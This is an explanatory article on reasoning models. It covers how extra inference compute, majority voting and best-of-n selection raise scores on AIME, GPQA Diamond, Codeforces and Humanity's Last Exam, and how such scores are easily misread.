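# Reasoning models and extra inference compute: how their gains on expert questions are measured

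## What a reasoning model does and how its answers are scored

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and by late 2026 nearly every leading model worked this way at least some of the time. Reasoning models scored far higher than their predecessors on exams in mathematics and science, including questions that normally require a specialist, but they also used far more computation on each question. The apparent size of the gain depends a good deal on how it is measured, and some common measures are easy to misread. It is harder still to measure whether the gain extends beyond questions with short, checkable answers.

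### Tokens and intermediate steps

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word long. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes the process. Software turns the question into a list of integers, one per token. The model runs that list through its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After the code fragment "const x = await", a well-trained model gives "fetch" a high probability and "banana" almost none. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes through the weights. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

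Each pass through the model uses a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work the pass can do in sequence. A model that must answer immediately has to do all its work in very few passes. If it writes intermediate steps first, it gets more passes, and each one can use the text that earlier passes produced.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few solved examples in front of each question and varied only whether the examples included the working. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The text a model writes before its answer became known as a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems,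 the method raised accuracy from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, since smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working. On single-step problems, the method helped very little or lowered accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone improved accuracy. They had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, before answering. Accuracy was about the same as when the model answered without any working. The same was true when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, which counts against the idea that reasoning helps only by making the model recall relevant knowledge.

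Theoretical work gives a reason why the dots failed. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer's depth limits how many operations it can carry out one after another, but T intermediate steps raise that limit to T. In their formal version, a transformer of fixed depth and precision that answers directly can compute only functions in a class called AC⁰, roughly what shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. With T steps, and an internal width that grows slowly with the input's length, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length brings little extra power, while a chain as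 long as the input brings more. It describes each intermediate token as a kind of memory, and dots store nothing useful.

These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute. They don't establish whether training finds that setting, or whether a given exam question needs serial work at all. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as composing permutations and repeated squaring. Shallow networks solved these tasks when they used a chain of thought, but without one, networks needed great depth or failed. This is good evidence that a chain of thought helps with calculation, but the theory doesn't predict a gain on a chemistry question that only requires remembering one fact.

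### From prompting to o1 and after

Language models were already writing out intermediate steps before 2022. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the practice to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models record intermediate computations, mostly for running programs. Kojima and colleagues then found that models would write out their steps without worked examples if the prompt included the sentence "Let's think step by step." But these steps were short and depended on the prompt.

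With o1, OpenAI moved this behaviour into training. The company reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had shaped the model's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one was failing. Its accuracy on the AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, rose with more reinforcement learning and with more compute when answering. OpenAI plotted both trends against compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains require repeatedly multiplying the compute.

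OpenAI showed users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the chain itself. It cited user experience, its competitive advantage, and its wish to be able to monitor the reasoning in unaltered form. Outside evaluators therefore had mainly the final answer to grade.

The full o1 followed on December 5, 2024, and OpenAI announced its successor o3 two weeks later, though it did not release the full model until April 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 at a lower cost, and published its weights. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer quickly or reason for an adjustable amount first. GPT-5 came out that August with a router that sent easy and hard requests to different models. Most 2026 models have the choice of how long to reason built in.

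### Three ways to spend more computation on a question

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The most direct way to use more of it is to generate a longer chain of thought, which reasoning training teaches the model to do.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and submit the most frequent answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, two months after chain-of-thought prompting was introduced. They sampled 40 chains for each question and counted only the final answers. The idea was that correct chains tend to agree on an answer more than wrong ones do. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

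The remaining way, best-of-n selection, also draws many answers, but a scoring model rates each one and the highest-rated answer is selected. *Compare to Correct* (2026) describes mixed methods that count votes but weight each one by the confidence attached to its chain.

OpenAI used all three methods for o1. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem. Any of these could be quoted as "o1's score", so a score needs to be reported with the method used to get it.

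The methods also differ in which questions they suit. Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or a letter, and Wang and colleagues say their method applies only where the answer comes from a fixed set. Taking a majority vote over legal memos, for example, would first require a way to decide when two memos agree. A scoring model avoids that problem, but the result then depends on the accuracy of its scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that reliable automatic checks exist in only a few domains, such as code with a test suite or a proof with a proof assistant. In other domains, the samples may well include a correct answer with no dependable way to identify it.

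### What the numbers mean

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly when it gives one answer to each. Because answers vary from run to run, testers often draw several per question and average the results. This average is still a pass@1 because each answer is scored separately. A consensus score, written cons@64 when there are 64 samples, is the accuracy of the most frequent answer. Models can rank differently on the two scores. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a case in which the model with the lower single-answer accuracy had the higher consensus score. Comparing one model's cons@64 with another's pass@1 is therefore misleading.

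Repeated runs make a score steadier only up to a point. Attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together, because some questions are harder than others. Bay and Yearick use a correction from survey statistics, under which n attempts are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same question. At ρ = 0.1, any number of attempts is worth fewer than ten independent ones. Rerunning a test of 198 questions therefore can't fully make up for its small number of questions.

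Gains in accuracy can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change in percent, and people often confuse the two. Wang and colleagues wrote their improvement on GSM8K as "+17.9%", meaning that accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The same result is a 32% relative increase in accuracy and a 41% relative decrease in the share of wrong answers.

Multiple-choice scores also have a floor, because blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small non-reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Llama-3-8B scored 27.3%, which gives a k of about 3%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2%, which gives about 12%.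 The formula is crude, since a model that can rule out two options guesses at better odds, but it shows that a score just above 25% is weak evidence of ability. Guessing adds almost nothing to scores on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

### What a vote does to a right or wrong answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority answer among five samples is right if at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 0.346, four with 0.259 and all five with 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.68. If each sample is instead right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.32.

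| Samples in the vote | Each right with probability 0.6 | Each right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the samples. For example, if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer will almost surely win a large enough vote. Bay and Yearick show that as samples are added, a consensus score levels off at the share of questions for which the right answer is the model's most common one.

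*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a two-answer case close to the example. A model judged whether pieces of coding work met given criteria, nine times for each criterion. It was right more often than not on 80.2% of the criteria, and voting raised accuracy on those to nearly 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed, because the same nine judgements determined which group each criterion was in. The more informative result is that extra votes could only lower accuracy on about a fifth of the criteria.

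Bahuguna found much the same on real exam questions, with 64 samples for each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen and on 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most of the losses were modest and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The average can fall on a test with a different mix of easy and hard questions, and *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derived conditions under which it first rises and then falls as the number of votes increases. The same arithmetic applies to any model, but Bahuguna's percentages should not be applied to o1 or its successors because they come from small models that do not reason at length.

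### What the term covers in late 2026

In 2024, reasoning models were easy to distinguish from other models. GPT-4o answered directly or after brief working, while o1 reasoned first. Most leading models now do both, and the user sets an effort level. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max" and estimates that the hidden reasoning, which customers pay for, takes anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per question. The effort setting controls the amount of reasoning only loosely. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude models may skip reasoning on simple requests at low and medium effort, and at "max" they always reason, with no limit on depth.

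Some models no longer let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept the setting "none", while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. The most complete list is in *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 always reason. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek's V4 models reason unless the user turns reasoning off, and Mistral's models reason only if the user turns it on.

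Testers can directly compare results with and without reasoning only on models that still let them turn it off, and several of the strongest do not. Even when reasoning is on, a model may not use it. According to the same page, GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on prompts they treat as easy, even at high effort. OpenAI and Anthropic report the number of reasoning tokens with each answer, so testers can at least check how much reasoning went into a score.

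## The 2024 launch results: GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 on the same tests

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published scores on the same exams for o1-preview, the still unreleased full o1, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The reasoning models scored far higher than GPT-4o on competition mathematics and graduate-level physics. The gains were smaller in other areas, and there were none on some writing tasks.

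### What the tests ask

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives students three hours to answer 15 questions. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs it, invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12, two earlier contests. The AIME has two versions a year, for a total of 30 questions. OpenAI evidently used both 2024 versions, because o1's consensus score of 83.3% is 25 questions out of 30. Only the final number counts, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning gets full credit.

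GPQA tests specialist science. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a testing tool, includes a sample question. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker has to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. The uncertainty in a state's energy is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The calculation takes one line, but a test-taker who doesn't remember the relation will probably have to guess.

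Codeforces hosts online programming contests. Contestants write programs that must give the right output on a set of tests, within time and memory limits. The site rates contestants with a system like the Elo ratings of chess and updates the ratings after each round (*FAIR*, 2025). International Grandmasters are rated from 2600 to 2999.

MMLU is the broadest of the four tests. Its four-option questions cover 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine, and many mainly require remembering a fact.

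This table has OpenAI's main results. All the scores are percentages for one answer per question, except the Codeforces ratings.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1258 | 1673 |

The text of OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, or 1.8 questions out of 15, but the appendix gives 9.3%. OpenAI did not explain the difference, which is small compared with the gap between either figure and o1's 74.4%.

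The claim that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the country and above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad depends on its AIME score of 13.9 out of 15 (93%), which it reached with 1,000 ranked attempts per problem. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. The MAA also selects students for the olympiad on their combined AIME and AMC 12 scores, so no AIME score is enough by itself.

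On MMLU, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects, but its average gain was only 2.8 points. GPT-4o's score left room for a gain of at most 12 points. o1 also scored 1.5 points below o1-preview. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if OpenAI ran all of them, the drop is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

OpenAI also split the GPQA Diamond scores by subject. It did not give the number of questions in each, but a consensus score must correspond to a whole number of right answers, and the published scores fit 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. The last column of this table shows how much each subject contributed to o1's overall gain of 26.7 points over GPT-4o, calculated from those counts.

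| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Contribution to o1's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 14.5 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 11.5 points |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 0.7 points |

The gain in biology amounts to between one and two questions, which is too few to establish whether o1 was better at biology than GPT-4o. In physics, o1 made about four fifths fewer errors than GPT-4o, and in chemistry about two fifths fewer. One likely reason for the difference is that more of the physics questions depend on a calculation, where writing out the steps helps most. OpenAI did not test that explanation, and the subjects may differ in other ways, such as how much obscure knowledge the questions require.

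By late 2026, GPQA Diamond could no longer distinguish between the leading models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models.

### What voting added

A vote among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score by nine points but its GPQA Diamond score by less than one, from 77.3% to 78.0%.

The answer format probably explains some of this. An AIME answer can be any of a thousand numbers, so careless slips tend to produce different wrong answers, which split the vote. GPQA has only three wrong options per question. A model that has a fact wrong will tend to choose the same wrong option each time, and a model that reasons correctly will tend to be marked wrong each time if the answer key is mistaken. The small gain on GPQA therefore suggests that most of o1's remaining errors there were consistent across attempts.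 Averages can't prove this, because voting may have helped on some questions and hurt on about as many others.

GPT-4o gained more from voting on GPQA, rising from 50.6% to 56.1%. Most of that gain came from physics, where its score rose from 59.5% to 68.6%, while its chemistry score rose from 40.2% to 43.0%. GPT-4o's errors seem to have varied more from one answer to the next in physics, which is also where o1 improved the most. But even with 64 votes, GPT-4o scored 21 points below a single answer from o1, so averaging out random errors doesn't account for all of o1's advantage.

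*Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website that collected early tests of o1, lists similar evidence from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch tried two ways of spending more inference compute on GPT-4o. Both raised its GPQA score, but GPT-4o still scored well below o1-preview when the models produced the same number of tokens.

OpenAI's appendix appears to misstate o1-preview's GPQA consensus score as 78.3%, slightly higher than o1's. The subject scores for o1-preview add up to 147 right answers out of 198, or 74.2%. If the subject scores are correct, voting added about one point to o1-preview's score as well, instead of five.

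### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, describes how the company calculated its Codeforces ratings from simulated contests. OpenAI ran the models on problems from the site's top division, taken from contests held after the training data ended, and searched for signs that the models had seen the problems before. It then estimated where each model would have ranked among the human entrants and calculated the rating that best fitted those ranks.

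o1's 1673 put it in the 89th percentile of competitors, o1-preview's 1258 in the 62nd and GPT-4o's 808 in the 11th. Under the standard Elo formula, the competitor with rating A finishes ahead of the one with rating B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). o1 would therefore finish ahead of o1-preview in about 92% of contests and ahead of GPT-4o in about 99%.

For these ratings, a model could submit ten programs for each problem, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Human entrants can resubmit too, but during the contest they see only the results of preliminary tests. According to the paper, OpenAI also trained o1 to write and run code while it works, so it can check a program before submitting it. Some of the difference in ratings may come from running code rather than from longer reasoning.

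OpenAI also entered a model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a high-school contest with six problems worth 600 points in total. The model, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with extra training on programming. Like the students, it had ten hours and could make up to 50 submissions per problem.

The score depended a good deal on the system around the model. OpenAI split each problem into its scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. The system grouped programs that gave the same output on 256 test inputs written by the model. It then ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function and the results of the available tests, and submitted programs from the best ones. This earned 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned 156 points on average.

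When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, which no student could have made, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The olympiad counts the best result on each subtask, so the system relied on the official grader to identify the right program. The model's samples included gold-medal work, but the system could not reliably select it.

o1-ioi's Codeforces rating also depended on the selection method. It rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, and to 2214 with the full selection system. o3, the successor to o1, later needed a much simpler method. It scored 395.64 on the same olympiad problems with 50 submissions each, which were the ones that used the most inference compute out of about 1,000 samples. OpenAI ran this test after the olympiad, but reports that the problems were not in o3's training data.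 An early version of o3 reached 2724 on Codeforces.

### Which answers people preferred

A program can check the answers to all of these exams. OpenAI also ran a preference test on difficult, open-ended prompts, in which its human trainers compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics. They did not in some language tasks, and they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, according to the news report *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

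o1-preview did better in public votes. It soon ranked first in every category on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models, according to The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena OpenAI o1 preview and o1 mini beat the competition*. It had just under 3,000 votes, far fewer than older models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since visitors bring their own prompts and a model can rank first in a broad category while being weak at one kind of writing. Neither test shows that the preferred answer was correct. Still, the trainers' votes are an early sign that reasoning training did not improve every kind of work.

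### How precise the scores are

A different set of 198 science questions would have produced somewhat different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). o1 scored 77.3% on 198 questions, so its standard error is 3.0 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 83%.

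When two models take separate tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives o1's 26.7-point lead over GPT-4o an interval from about 18 to 36 points. Its lead over o1-preview is 4.0 points with a standard error of 4.3, which is weak evidence that o1 was better at science. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error because models tend to struggle with the same questions. The launch results contain only averages, so outsiders could not make that comparison.

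The AIME scores are much less precise. For o1's 74.4% on 30 questions, the standard error is 8 points. The usual formula is also unreliable on tests this small. Using simulated tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For GPT-4o on the AIME, the formula gives an interval from −1% to 20%, although no model can score below zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives about 3% to 25% for GPT-4o and 57% to 87% for o1. All these intervals assume one answer per question, so they are slightly too wide for scores averaged over several. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is still far too large to be a sampling accident.

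### What else differed between the models

OpenAI chose the tests and described them as "reasoning-heavy". The gains looked smaller on work less like an exam. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. o1-preview's lead was 35 points on the AIME and 23 on GPQA Diamond.

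OpenAI also ran o1 at its maximum setting for inference compute but did not state how many tokens or how much money each question took. Customers using a lower setting might see lower scores. Results from Inspect Evals in December 2025 illustrate how much this can matter. GPT-5.1, released more than a year after o1-preview, scored 65.2% on GPQA Diamond and finished all 198 questions in about two minutes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% but took 70 minutes. GPT-5.1's speed suggests that it did little or no reasoning.

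OpenAI's scaling chart plots o1's AIME accuracy against compute, but it does not show how far the gains continue. *Reasoning Model Evaluations* lists an outside attempt to extend the chart with o1-mini, a smaller model in the same family. Accuracy on the 30 questions rose up to a budget of about 130,000 tokens, then levelled off at around 70%, even with voting.

The models' training data also differed. In the o1 system card, a safety report, OpenAI wrote that the training data included reasoning data, scientific literature, and paywalled content and specialised archives from partners. A model trained on more chemistry may well answer more chemistry questions correctly, however long it reasons. The launch comparison therefore measured the combined effect of new data, reasoning training, more inference compute and, in programming, the ability to run code. It is good evidence that the combination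 worked on these exams, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

### Checks by outsiders

A developer might also exaggerate its scores. Epoch AI checked for this by comparing eight models' published GPQA Diamond scores with the scores from its own runs. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% against Epoch's 84.5%, and DeepSeek's R1 had 71.5% against 71.7%. The published score exceeded Epoch's by the most for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at 2.8 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

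o1 was not one of the eight, so this is only indirect support for OpenAI's launch scores. The check would also miss small exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, while voting added less than one point to o1's score, so a developer that quietly reported a consensus score for a similar model would have passed. The audit does make it unlikely that developers were routinely inflating GPQA scores by five or ten points. Epoch's own benchmark data also put o1 far ahead of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and on the hardest MATH problems, as reported in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

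Outside researchers began testing o1-preview within weeks. In *Evaluation of OpenAI o1*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it in fields from radiology to chip design. They reported a success rate of 83.3% on competitive programming problems and 100% on high-school mathematics, with occasional errors on simpler problems. Their programming test seems to have had only 12 problems, so 83.3% would mean 10 correct answers, with a Wilson interval from 55% to 95%. That sample is too small to compare with OpenAI's programming rating, which put the same model in the 62nd percentile.

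The results gathered in *Reasoning Model Evaluations* are more mixed. The share of USA Computing Olympiad problems solved at the first attempt rose from 11.2% to 33.9%. On four sets of questions from a Japanese certification exam for X-ray work, GPT-4o scored between 57.5% and 70.0%, and o1-preview scored between 71.1% and 86.5%.

Results were weaker on tests that required a model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps. o1-preview showed no significant improvement on a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. On GAIA, which combines web browsing with other everyday research tasks, o1-mini scored 37%, against 35% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from Anthropic. o1-mini is a weaker model than o1 and ran in a standard agent framework, so its score may understate what o1 could do. The website's compilers also warn that researchers tend to test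 models on tasks where they expect an improvement and may not report the failures.

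## Science questions after GPQA

In 2024, o1 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Two years later, the test barely distinguished between leading models, and researchers had moved on to harder science tests. Some of these require more obscure knowledge, and others have models carry out pieces of real research. Reasoning models improved quickly on both kinds, but faulty answer keys, refusals and the use of tools make many scores hard to compare.

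### GPQA Diamond near its ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Between them is o1, which scored 77.3% on the Diamond subset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, reports 96.0%. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, lists almost the same score, 96.3%, on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page.

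A score of 96% is about 190 right answers out of 198, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The six models in OpenAI's table, from three companies, all score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions. Most of the differences between neighbouring models could easily be chance, and researchers call a test in this state saturated.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. If a share f of the keyed answers is wrong, a model can't score above 1 − f unless it gives some of the same wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore consistent with up to about eight faulty questions, or 4% of the test. The number could be higher if models have learned wrong answers from copies of the test online, and it is lower if some of the eight errors are the model's own.

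A few of the test's questions are also probably faulty because of how it was built. From the New World, a blog, quotes the original GPQA paper as saying that experts agreed with the answer key on 74% of questions, after a conservative allowance for their own clear mistakes. The stricter selection for the Diamond subset should have removed most questions with wrong keys, but some could have survived by chance, since two experts guessing at random among four options would both match the key one time in sixteen.

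A newer problem is that Anthropic's recent models decline some biology and chemistry questions as a precaution against misuse, and testers can have an older model answer those instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's run with this fallback, and 55.56% if refusals count as failures. So about 75 of the roughly 185 correct answers came from Claude Opus 4.8. The higher score fairly describes what a customer using the fallback gets, but it is a poor measure of Claude Fable 5 itself.

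### Epoch AI's case that the format is exhausted

GPQA followed a common recipe. The questions contain only text, a program can grade the answers, and human experts can solve them within hours and do better than the models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that this recipe is now obsolete in science, mathematics and coding because it has become very difficult to find questions that meet all the conditions at once.

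Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of them. For example, test designers can add images. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the instruction manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Designers can also set much longer tasks, or accept work that only a human can judge, such as a law review article. Finally, they can set problems that no human has solved, which can still be easy to grade if a program can check a solution.

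All of these take more time and money than a set of exam questions. Epoch still sees a use for reasoning tests, because a narrower test can help explain why a model fails at a long practical task.

In late 2026, models could still score higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of short, gradable questions, though how much higher is uncertain because experts dispute many of its answers. The claim about the format is therefore slightly too strong if it means that no such questions are left.

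### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described it as designed to be the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that the two organisations and the question writers published in *Nature*, drops the word "final".

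Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the 2,500 public questions for a share of a $500,000 prize fund and the offer of co-authorship. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. The rest covers computer science, engineering, the humanities and other fields. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The others need an exact short answer, such as the number of paired tendons that a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, or the translation of an inscription in Palmyrene script.

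Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could also pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped reduce these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the public set and a private one.

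This filter makes early scores low by construction and hides differences between the models used in it. Suppose GPT-4o can reliably answer 20 questions out of 100, and o1 can answer the same 20 and 40 more. The filter removes all 60, so both models score zero on the 40 that remain, although o1 could answer three times as many of the original questions.

In practice the scores were above zero because a model's answers vary. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of missing that question during screening and may then answer it correctly in the real test. The organisers therefore warn against giving much weight to small changes near zero.

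These are some of the scores in the *Nature* paper.

| Model | Reasoning model | Used in the filter | HLE score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Yes | 4.6 |
| o1 | Yes | Yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | Yes | No | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No | 21.6 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | 25.3 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is too large to be chance, but its size means little outside this filtered set. Newer models had an advantage because the organisers had not filtered out the questions those particular models could answer. That advantage may have been small, at least at first. DeepSeek's R1, which the organisers had not used as a filter, scored only half a point more than o1 on HLE, and the two performed about equally well on other tests. GPT-5's 25.3% is therefore probably mostly real improvement,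 though GPT-5's developers could have seen the public questions. The organisers kept a private set for this reason.

The organisers also sorted answers by length. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of tokens up to about 16,000 and then fell, and the paper concludes that a larger reasoning budget is not always best. The data don't establish that, because the models set their own reasoning length. They probably wrote the longest chains on the questions that were hardest for them, and would have got many of those wrong on any budget. A fair test would run the same questions at different budgets.

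### Wrong answers in the key

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit whose title said that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were "likely wrong". The HLE organisers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that this review found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The organisers estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on an audit in which students from leading US universities worked through 200 questions in full.

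Much of the gap between 30% and 18% comes from the rule for counting a question as faulty. When the organisers flagged every question that even one expert disputed, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. They preferred to have several reviewers discuss each case with the question's author, because a reviewer sometimes lacked a necessary fact, such as a finding in a decades-old paper. This is reasonable, but authors have an interest in defending their questions, and the organisers have an interest in defending the test. Even by the organisers' lower figure, nearly one answer in five in these subjects is in dispute.

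The filter probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Such questions almost always pass, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, they would account for about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that got through, or 16%. The reviewers who followed were not expected to check every solution in full. Any test that keeps only the questions current models get wrong will collect bad questions unless someone checks the answers independently.

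The organisers have corrected errors that users reported and have announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version. Artificial Analysis now uses the HLE-Diamond subset instead of the full test in its Intelligence Index, which averages several tests. Scores on a subset should not be compared with scores on the full 2,500 questions.

### HLE scores in late 2026

On the full test, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. Developers report higher scores for models that can use tools such as web search. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, lists 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

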